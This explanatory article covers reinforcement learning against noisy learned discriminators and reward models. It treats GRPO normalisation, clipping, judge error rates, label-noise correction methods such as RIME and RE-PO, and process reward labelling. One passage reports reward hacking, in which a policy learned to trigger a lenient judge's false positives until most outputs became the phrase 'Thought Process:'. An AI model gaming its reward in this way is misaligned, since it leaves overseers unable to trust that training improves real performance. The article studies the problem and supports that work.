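# Reinforcement Learning from a Noisy Learned Discriminator: How Label and Reward Errors Affect the Policy

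## How a learned discriminator becomes a reward and what errors it makes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, based on how good the result is. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more common. In a board game, the rules supply the reward. Many other tasks have no formula for it, such as writing a good summary or having a robot look at a cluttered table from enough angles to count what is on it. Engineers therefore often train a second model, called a learned discriminator, to evaluate the behaviour, and turn its output into the reward.

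The discriminator learns from examples, some of which are mislabeled, and also makes errors of its own. The training algorithm usually has no access to the true reward, meaning the reward the designer intends, so it updates the policy on the discriminator's incorrect outputs just as it does on the correct ones. The harm depends on the kind of error and on how the algorithm processes the discriminator's output before updating the policy.

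### Policy, reward and advantage

The policy is the part of the program that chooses actions. It is a function that gives each available action a probability, depending on the situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many episodes, turning the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than leaving it off, so the probability of turning it on rises. When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole answer.

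Policy-gradient methods are one common way to shift these probabilities. They sample an answer y to a prompt x, observe its reward r, and move the policy's parameters in the direction

r · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Averaged over many samples, these steps increase the expected reward.

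A single sample gives a poor estimate of the average gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the method, because the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance. If every reward lies between 9 and 10, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled answer, and only the small differences between these increases show which answers are better. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward on that prompt, from the reward r. The difference, r − b, is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

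Subtracting a baseline b does not bias the update. Its expected contribution is b times the sum over all answers of π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x), which equals b times the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the answer being evaluated, a condition that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states. Using the average reward of a group of G answers as the baseline violates this condition slightly, because the average includes each answer's own reward. The only effect is to multiply the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

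If a noisy judge scores every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, subtracting the average of those rewards as a baseline cancels the error. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt affect the policy.

### From a judgement to an update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one training step into four operations. The policy samples several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each answer, the algorithm converts the scores into advantages, and then it updates the policy's parameters.

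*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) separates the scoring into a discriminator that outputs a probability and a reward function that turns the probability into the number the policy receives. In one of the paper's tasks, the policy moves a small window across a cluttered image, and the discriminator uses these glimpses to estimate which digit the image contains. With ten equally likely digits, a discriminator with no information would give the correct digit a probability of 0.10.

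Suppose the discriminator assigns the right digit a probability of 0.30. A logarithmic reward is then ln 0.30 − ln 0.10 = 1.10, and a linear reward is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the probability is only 0.02, the logarithmic reward is −1.61 and the linear one is −0.08. The penalty for the low probability is larger than the reward for the high one under the logarithm, but less than half as large under the linear rule. If the low probability was a mistake, the choice of function determines how much that mistake affects the reward. In the broad sense, reward shaping covers any such transformation of the discriminator's output. In a narrower sense, it covers only transformations that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

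### Three ways to arrange the training

Systems differ in when the discriminator learns. In the digit task, it starts untrained and learns alongside the policy. Li and colleagues describe a resulting loop in which an immature discriminator gives the policy noisy rewards, and an immature policy collects uninformative glimpses for the discriminator to learn from. They place unsupervised skill discovery in the same family. In that setting, an agent receives a random label, moves through a set of rooms, and earns reward according to how well the discriminator can infer the label from its behaviour.

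Training on human preferences usually fits the reward model first and then trains the policy against it. The standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT largely followed. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts, then optimised the language model against it on 31,000 prompts. The reward model, which outputs a score, stays fixed while the policy changes, but its errors can still change. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the policy moves towards answers further and further from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

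A verifier marks each answer pass or fail, normally as 1 or 0. Lambert traces this method from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that applied it to about 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1, which used it on a large scale for reasoning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by how they check answers. Some compare the final answer with a key, and some execute the response, for example by running a program against unit tests. Others are language models that judge the response against a reference.

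Of these, only the language models are learned discriminators in the strict sense. A string-matching rule is not learned, but it can also pass wrong answers and fail right ones, and the same arithmetic applies to errors from either source. Training can also combine these kinds of reward, as the last reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek R1 did with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and preference reward models.

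### What group normalisation cancels

Much of the work on pass-or-fail rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G answers to one prompt and computes the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

where m is the mean of the group's rewards, s is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take eight answers of which two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58.

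If we replace every reward r with a·r + c, where a is positive, the mean becomes a·m + c and the standard deviation becomes a·s. The constant c drops out of the numerator, the factor a cancels between numerator and denominator, and the advantages stay the same (ignoring ε). Rewards of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 again, and so do rewards of 105 and 100.

When a reward has only two possible values, any function that keeps a pass above a failure amounts to a shift and a stretch, because a straight line runs through any two points. GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so applying the same such function to the whole group cannot change the update. To make a difference, a method has to change which answers pass, intervene after the normalisation, or use scores that take more than two values. In a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by s,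 a shift still cancels, but a stretch acts like a larger learning rate.

If the answers in a group all pass or all fail, their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the update's size is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so evenly split groups have the most weight and unanimous groups have none. If the policy passes with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. They put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

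### Reward clipping and ratio clipping

Reward clipping, one of two different operations called clipping, cuts the reward off at a limit. Li and colleagues reason that a good discriminator should seldom give the true label less than its prior probability, which is 0.10 in the digit task, so they set the linear reward to zero whenever the discriminator's probability falls below that prior. For a probability of 0.04, the plain linear reward is −0.06 and the clipped reward is 0.

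Ratio clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, and GRPO took it over. Both algorithms can take several steps on one batch of samples, and too many steps in one direction can wreck the policy. Let w be an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. PPO maximises the average of

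min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where clip holds w inside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c, and c might be 0.2. An action that began at probability 0.10 and has a positive advantage gives the optimiser no further gain once it passes 0.12. With a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.08. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result obtained. The average score was 0.82 with c at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. Even so, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, the method limits the incentive to move the ratio and puts no hard bound on the ratio itself.

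Ratio clipping does not change the reward, so a wrong answer that the judge has passed keeps its positive advantage. Clipping only slows the rise in that answer's probability within one batch, and the next batch starts from the raised probability. Ten successive increases of 20% multiply a probability by about six. Reward clipping is applied before the advantage is calculated and can change it, so it can remove some errors, but it also discards any real information beyond the limit.

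### Counting a judge's errors

Two rates describe the errors of a pass-or-fail judge. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rewards. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers to which it refuses a reward. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that misleads. Rad and colleagues use δ for the two rates, and Gupta and Joshi use ρ for the same quantities.

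Take 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and a judge with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| All answers | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The judge accepts 38 answers, 32 of which are right, so its precision is 84%. Its J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70, which is the difference between the average reward for a right answer (0.80) and for a wrong one (0.10). When errors are purely random, the sign of J determines whether training pushes the policy towards right answers or away from them.

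If GRPO treated the hundred answers as one group, the mean reward would be 0.38 and the standard deviation 0.485, so every accepted answer would get an advantage of +1.28 and every rejected answer −0.78. The 6 wrong answers that were accepted would get the same positive advantage as the 32 right ones, and the 8 right answers that were rejected would get the same negative advantage as the 54 wrong ones.

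Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. If a weaker policy gets only 10 answers in 100 right, the same judge accepts 8 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so precision falls to 47% while J stays at 0.70. J also doesn't show how errors divide between false positives and false negatives, because it depends only on the sum of the two rates. A judge with an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.10 also has a J of 0.70, but it would accept 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones from the original hundred.

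False positives can reinforce wrong answers on prompts the policy cannot solve. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect judge fails them all and the group does not change the policy. With a false positive rate of 0.10 and independent errors, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight passes. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible for a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards.

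Measured error rates vary widely. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives (J of about 0.90). A language model in the same role had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% (J of about 0.50). These rates can change with the answers being judged. In another study in the survey, the FPR of a verifier working without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger. That comparison was made outside reinforcement learning, but training a policy also changes the answers its judge has to assess.

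### Four kinds of error

The error rates don't measure whether an error repeats or whether the policy can cause it, and both matter a great deal in training.

A discriminator that is still learning makes estimation errors, which Li and colleagues define as the gap between its probability and the one an ideal discriminator would give. Suppose that early in training on the digit task, the window has passed over the whole of a 7. The discriminator still spreads its probability over all ten digits and gives the 7 only 0.08, so the linear reward for a good search is negative. A trained discriminator would be almost certain of the digit, so the same glimpses would earn a high reward later in training. These errors tend to shrink as the discriminator improves, but they are largest when the policy is also least developed.

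Random flips reverse a verdict by chance, at a rate that depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Cases that fit this description cleanly are mostly artificial. Rad and colleagues, for example, trained a small language model to write Python programs and corrupted the pass-or-fail rewards at rates they chose. They also name incomplete unit tests as a natural source of noise, but random flips only approximate that noise. A test suite that misses an edge case passes the same faulty program every time, so its errors may look random across thousands of problems but are systematic on any one problem.

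A persistent wrong label causes the same error every time its problem comes up. Suppose the answer key to a mathematics problem says 12 when the correct answer is 15. Every response of 15 fails and only responses ending in 12 pass, so sampling more answers does not average the error away. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries have annotation errors. The examples used to train a discriminator can also have wrong labels, and the discriminator may then repeat the mistake on answers that resemble those examples.

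An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, some language-model judges approve a response that is only a colon. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve stock phrases that open a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". This is reward hacking, in which the received reward rises while the true reward falls or stalls.

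The hundred answers show why the error count alone cannot predict such an outcome. The judge passes 6 of the 60 wrong ones, so its FPR is 0.10 when training starts. If those six are random flips, they share nothing that the policy can learn, and the next batch will contain a different six. But if all six begin with the same phrase, and the judge passes any answer that begins that way, each update makes the phrase more common and the FPR rises as it spreads.

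## From wrong labels to wrong scores

The kind of error in a learned discriminator's training labels partly determines whether its scoring mistakes share a feature that the policy can learn. Some labelling errors only compress the discriminator's scores, which group normalisation can undo. Others change which of two answers scores higher.

### Symmetric flips

Suppose a classifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Let η be the true probability that an answer is right, given everything the classifier can see of it. An annotator now flips each label with probability e, whatever the answer looks like. The label "right" then has two sources: right answers whose label stayed as it was, with probability (1 − e)η, and wrong answers whose label flipped, with probability e(1 − η). Together they make

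e + (1 − 2e)η

and an ideal classifier with unlimited data learns this number in place of η. At e = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.26. The order survives, but the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.48. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) derives the same factor, 1 − 2e, for a simple classifier built from averages of the examples. With two classes, the best decision rule stays the same for any flip rate below one half, as *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and beyond it the order reverses.

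GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of the formula, which only shifts and rescales η. For example, using true probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 as the rewards for four answers gives advantages of +1.24, +0.58, −0.41 and −1.40. Flipping 20% of the labels changes the scores to 0.74, 0.62, 0.44 and 0.26, but the advantages stay the same. *ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds even when every group has its own shift and scale, and *SetGRPO* (2026) found no systematic change in the training signal after applying such transformations to fixed groups of responses.

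The cancellation requires a reward that is linear in the probability. With a logarithmic reward, the third answer's advantage moves from 0.00 to −0.21, because stretching the probabilities uniformly does not stretch their logarithms uniformly.

It also requires an ideal classifier. Normalisation enlarges whatever differences remain in a group, including the classifier's own fitting errors. *ViRA* shows that if seven of eight answers tie and the last scores lower by any amount, the last gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in the training of language-model agents, where normalisation stretched a tiny bonus reward into advantages of 5 to 9. With 40% of labels flipped, the gap between the 0.9 and the 0.1 answer is only 0.16, so a fitting error of 0.05 is 31% of the gap, compared with 6% when the labels are clean. More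 labels can reduce the error, but matching the relative precision of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, which is about 3 times at a flip rate e of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### Unequal and content-dependent flips

Annotators may err more often in one direction. Let μ be the share of right answers they label wrong, and ν the share of wrong answers they label right. The ideal classifier then learns

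ν + (1 − μ − ν)η

which is the formula that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from. The factor 1 − μ − ν is Youden's index again, this time for the annotator. With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, an answer that is as likely right as wrong scores 0.40, and an answer needs a true probability of 0.67 to score 0.50. The order is still intact. In a study of gamma-ray data, *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the point that noisy labels of this kind can still teach the best scoring function, and that only the decision threshold is hard to find.

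The threshold matters for a pass-or-fail verdict, but not for a continuous score under group normalisation. A discriminator that passes everything scoring above 0.50 would now fail answers with true probabilities between 0.50 and 0.67, and no later rescaling can reverse those failures. Some training schemes create such one-sided errors by design, for instance by labelling all of the agent's own behaviour as failure.

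If the flip rate depends on the content, label errors can change the order of the scores. Suppose annotators misread terse solutions and flip 40% of the labels on them, but flip only 5% of the labels on solutions with full explanations. A terse solution with a true probability of 0.8 then scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, while a well-explained one with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. The discriminator scores the worse solution higher, and a policy trained on it would learn to write longer explanations whether or not they improve the answer.

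Content-dependent flips don't always change the order of the scores. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad class of them leaves the order unchanged. For example, with symmetric flips at rate e, a clean score η ends up (1 − 2e)(η − 0.5) from one half. If annotators err most on borderline answers, the scores closest to one half shrink towards it by the largest factor, so the order stays the same. The spacing between scores still changes, so normalisation no longer restores the original advantages.

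### Memorised labels

An ideal classifier averages over the labels of many similar answers. A real training set usually has one label per answer, and a large network has enough parameters to fit each label, including the wrong ones.

If an example's label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one. Pan, Yang and colleagues conclude that training forces the model to memorise errors where ρ is high, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues the same. Their formula averages over the labels annotators might have given, but the training set contains only the label they did give. The loss on a mislabelled example therefore trains the model only towards the wrong label, even if ρ was low. Similar examples with correct labels counteract this, and their effect tends to be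 stronger early in training, because networks learn general patterns before they fit individual exceptions.

Memorisation can therefore turn an annotator's chance slip into a persistent error of the finished reward model.

Pan, Yang and colleagues corrupted three sets of human and machine ratings with flip rates that varied by example, then tested reward models on clean labels. On one set, HelpSteer, a model trained directly on the noisy labels had an R² of −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average. Their method keeps 5% of the labels clean, uses them to estimate a flip rate for each example, and corrects the loss with those rates. It had an R² of 0.343, compared with 0.100 for a version that used one flip rate for all examples.

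A low R² doesn't prove that the reward model ranked answers wrongly, because compressing the scores also lowers it. The trained policies are better evidence. Qwen3-8B, a language model trained with GRPO against each reward model, scored 0.665 on HarmBench, a safety test, with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with the corrected one. GRPO's normalisation would have cancelled a uniform compression, so the uncorrected reward model must have misjudged some answers relative to others. The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to memorisation, because the injected flips already depended on the content. Experiments with random flips, mostly on preference labels, come closer to isolating the effect of memorisation.

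### Preference labels

In preference data the annotator picks the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability of choosing A is

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so equal scores give 0.50 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

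Under the Bradley–Terry model, some inconsistency on close calls is expected. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless choice. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory, though with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

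Label flips on top of this inconsistency distort the scores. At e = 0.2, a choice probability of 0.90 falls to 0.74, and the score gap that fits it falls from 2.2 to 1.05. The probability cannot exceed 0.80 however much better one answer is, so the gap cannot exceed 1.39. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the distortion is not a uniform rescaling. If three answers are spaced 2.2 apart, the flipped labels imply a gap of 1.05 between neighbours but only 1.34 between the two ends, where consistent scores would need 2.10. No three scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compared.

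Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets. As the flip rate rose, the reward models' choice probabilities moved closer to 0.5, as the algebra predicts. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, although the paper describes accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong. If a model's peak were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, and guessing gets 50%.

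The biggest base model lost the most accuracy. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama2-7B kept 79% of its peak accuracy, while models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters kept 89% and 90%. This would be expected if larger networks memorise more. But the chat version of Llama2-7B, which had already been trained on part of the dataset, kept 93%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

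Random label noise can also cause reward errors that depend on content. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.757, and some categories of question were more sensitive than others. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) swapped up to half of the numerical ratings of simulated agents between episodes, and the reward model's error grew at different rates in different tasks. Neither these experiments nor that of Shen and colleagues measured how the errors affected a policy.

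### Filtering labels by their loss

Robotics researchers ran into the problem early, because they often train a reward model on only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons between short clips of behaviour. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a three-part method that cleans the labels while the reward model and the policy are still learning.

RIME first filters the labels by their loss, which is −ln p when the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability p. Suppose the loss on correctly labelled pairs never exceeds b. The model then gives every true winner a probability of at least exp(−b), and the other clip at most 1 − exp(−b). A wrong label records that other clip as the winner, so its loss is at least −ln(1 − exp(−b)), or about −ln b + b/2. With b = 0.2 this threshold is 1.71, so the filter would flag any label to which the model gives a probability below 18%.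 RIME sets b to the largest loss among the pairs that passed the filter at the last update. It also adds a tolerance to the threshold, because a changing policy keeps producing unfamiliar clips on which even correct labels have high losses. The tolerance depends on how widely the losses vary, and it shrinks as training goes on.

In the second part, RIME flips the label of any pair whose loss exceeds 6.9, meaning that the model gives the recorded winner less than a one-in-a-thousand chance, and trains on the flipped label. It leaves out pairs whose loss falls between the two thresholds.

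The third part is a warm start. The filter relies on the reward model's predictions, so it is useless while those predictions are random. Before any labels arrive, the agent explores and earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, then keeps the reward model, the policy and the policy's value estimates once labels arrive.

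Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a scripted teacher whose choices they reversed at a fixed rate. The first three columns of results use the same number of labels.

| Task (measure) | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button-press (success, %) | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 |

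Performance held up fairly well with up to 20% of labels wrong and then dropped sharply, but doubling the number of labels recovered much of the loss. With the larger number of labels and 30% of them wrong, PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on, reached 431 on Walker and 22.0% on Button-press. RIME's Button-press result fell from 80.0% to 35.1% without the filter, to 51.4% without the label flips, and to 64.7% without the warm start. On Walker, the warm start mattered most.

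RIME did better in a small trial with people than these figures would suggest. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged hopper, and nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with an expert's reward function. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels. Random errors at that rate would leave very little signal in 100 labels, so the students probably made most of their errors on clips of similar quality.

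Flipping suspect labels has helped language models too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model by flipping the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model disagreed with, and policies trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the original labels.

### Errors the filter cannot see

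Loss-based filtering assumes that the reward model has a high loss on wrong labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on the content of the clips. In one version, the teacher errs on clips that look alike. In another, the errors depend on the forces in the robot's joints, and in a third, they fall on the pairs whose scores the reward model predicts to be closest. Hybrid versions combine these rules.

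The third version, margin noise, shows the weakness most clearly. When the model cannot separate the two clips in a pair, it gives each a probability near 0.5, so a wrong label has a loss of about 0.69. In the example above, the filter acts only when the loss reaches 1.71, so the wrong label stays in the training data. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs.

| Task and noise | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
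|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, margin | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah, the policy learned almost nothing from labels with 40% margin noise, but with 40% uniform noise it still achieved nearly half the score it reached at 10% noise. On Walker, margin noise was, if anything, easier to handle than uniform noise. Across three tasks, 10% content-dependent noise gave lower average returns than 10% uniform noise in 83% of comparisons. The gap in any single comparison is less certain because returns often varied by 100 points or more between runs.

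RIME also lost its lead over methods that don't filter noise. It was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE, an older method with no noise filter, tended to be the most stable.

Content-dependent errors can also do less harm than random ones at the same rate. If two clips are nearly equal in true reward, choosing the wrong one adds little error to the reward model. Li, Kethireddy and Das found this effect using vision-language models as teachers. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole, a model with 7 billion parameters got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, yet the policy reached a return of −201. With uniform noise at the same rate, the return was −2,237. Most of the teacher's errors were on similar images. On a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal, three teachers had error rates from 30% to 46%, and no policy succeeded.

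### Estimating how reliable each label is

Weighting a label is a gentler alternative to discarding or flipping it. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and three related methods, which train a language model directly on preference pairs. These methods use no separate reward model, so the language model's own probabilities for the two answers determine which one it ranks higher.

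RE-PO gives each annotator a reliability q, the probability that a label from that person is correct. If the language model puts the probability that the recorded winner is truly better at p, the probability of seeing that label is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is the flip formula with e = 1 − q. The first term covers correct labels, so its share of the total is the probability w that this label is correct. For an annotator with q = 0.9 and a model that gives the recorded winner p = 0.2, w is 0.69. At p = 0.05 it drops to 0.32. Training then counts the recorded choice with weight w and the opposite choice with weight 1 − w, so below one half the label mostly works in reverse. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the two steps alternate.

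With DPO on Mistral-7B, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, from 28.5% to 35.5%. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, did better than RE-PO on one of the four methods for each model.

The seven-point gain also depends on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%, only two to three points above plain DPO. Those datasets don't record who labelled what, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one annotator. On MultiPref, which identifies 227 human annotators, Llama-3-8B improved from 36.7% to 41.1%.

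Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability if the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. RIME is circular in the same way, since both methods use the predictions of the model being trained to determine which labels to trust. A single reliability value per annotator also cannot represent someone who is careful about facts but careless about tone. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this by letting the flip probability depend on the content and on how the two answers relate.

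### Labels for single reasoning steps

Some reward models score every step of a solution rather than the final answer. Human labels for single steps are expensive, so developers often generate labels by sampling. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why step labels can be wrong in both directions. A faulty step can get a positive label because the model later corrects the mistake, and a sound step can get a negative label because the model makes a mistake later.

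The labelling rule samples eight continuations from each step and accepts the step if at least one succeeds. If the model recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, the mistake is accepted with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, the step is rejected with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Sampling more continuations would accept more sound steps, but also more faulty ones. Both errors depend on the problem and on the model that writes the continuations, so they are content-dependent from the start.

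The repair has two stages. First, a language model reads the successful continuations of a step and discards, for that step, any in which a later step explicitly corrects it. For solutions written by one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the labels' agreement with human judgements from an F1 score of 0.521 to 0.685. Second, Xie and colleagues train the reward model on the filtered labels and use it to score the steps. Where score and label differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, so a step labelled 0 that scores 0.8 is relabelled 0.8. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They argue that the first stage leaves so little noise that a large difference is more likely to come from a wrong label than from an error by the reward model.

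On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, average F1 rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. Most of the gain came from fewer false positives. On the benchmark's grade-school problems, accuracy on faulty solutions rose from 33.2% to 65.5%, while accuracy on sound ones rose only from 92.7% to 95.1%.

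The gain was much smaller when the reward model had to choose among eight finished solutions to a problem. Its choices were right 71.5% of the time with the raw labels and 75.9% after both stages. Taking the single most probable solution would have given 72.7%, so the reward model trained on raw labels did worse than no reward model. A majority vote among the eight answers gave 75.8%, almost the same as the model after both stages. Xie and colleagues did not use the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could also learn to produce the faulty steps the model still accepts.

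## Discriminators trained together with the policy

When the discriminator learns alongside the policy, perfectly labelled data doesn't guarantee good rewards, because the policy determines which behaviour the discriminator learns from. Uninformative behaviour leads to noisy rewards, which in turn lead to more uninformative behaviour. Li and colleagues named this setting internally rewarded reinforcement learning, because the reward comes from a model inside the training system and not directly from the environment.

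### Three tasks

Li and colleagues studied the loop in three tasks. In the digit task, each 60 × 60 pixel image contains one whole digit and four fragments of other digits. The policy moves a 4 × 4 pixel window, and the discriminator predicts the digit after 18 moves. If the window spends most of those moves on the background, the discriminator learns from glimpses that show little of the digit.

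The second task is unsupervised skill discovery on a four-room grid of 104 cells. The agent starts each episode in the top left corner with one of 128 labels, chosen at random, and takes 20 steps. The discriminator then predicts the label from the agent's final cell. A label becomes a skill when it reliably leads the agent to a cell that no other label leads to. The agent can reach all but one of the cells in those 20 steps, so it can learn at most 103 skills.

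In the third task, a simulated humanoid robot counts objects of one kind, such as small blue cubes, on a table. In 80% of scenes, a larger object hides one of them. The robot can move around the table 30 degrees at a time, up to six times, and the policy also chooses when to stop and count.

The label is a property of the scene in the digit and cube tasks, but in skill discovery it is a random number, unrelated to the agent's behaviour until the policy learns to act differently under different labels.

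### The mutual-information reward

In all three tasks, a good trajectory (the record of what the agent observed and did) reveals the label. Mutual information measures how much it reveals. For a label y and a trajectory τ, it is

I(y; τ) = E[ log p(y | τ) − log p(y) ]

where p(y) is the label's probability before the episode, p(y | τ) is its true probability given the trajectory, and E is the average over labels and trajectories. It is zero if trajectories carry no information about the label, and it is highest if they always identify it.

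Nobody can compute p(y | τ) directly, so the discriminator's estimate q(y | τ) takes its place:

E[ log q(y | τ) − log p(y) ]

This expression falls short of the true mutual information by the average of log p(y | τ) − log q(y | τ). That average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The expression is therefore a lower bound, which Barber and Agakov published in 2003. The policy can raise it by maximising the reward

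r = log q(y | τ) − log p(y)

With 128 equally likely labels, the reward is 7 bits when the discriminator is certain of the correct label and 0 bits when it gives every label the same probability. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts the average reward into a number of skills by raising 2 to the power of that average, so an average of 5 bits means 32 skills.

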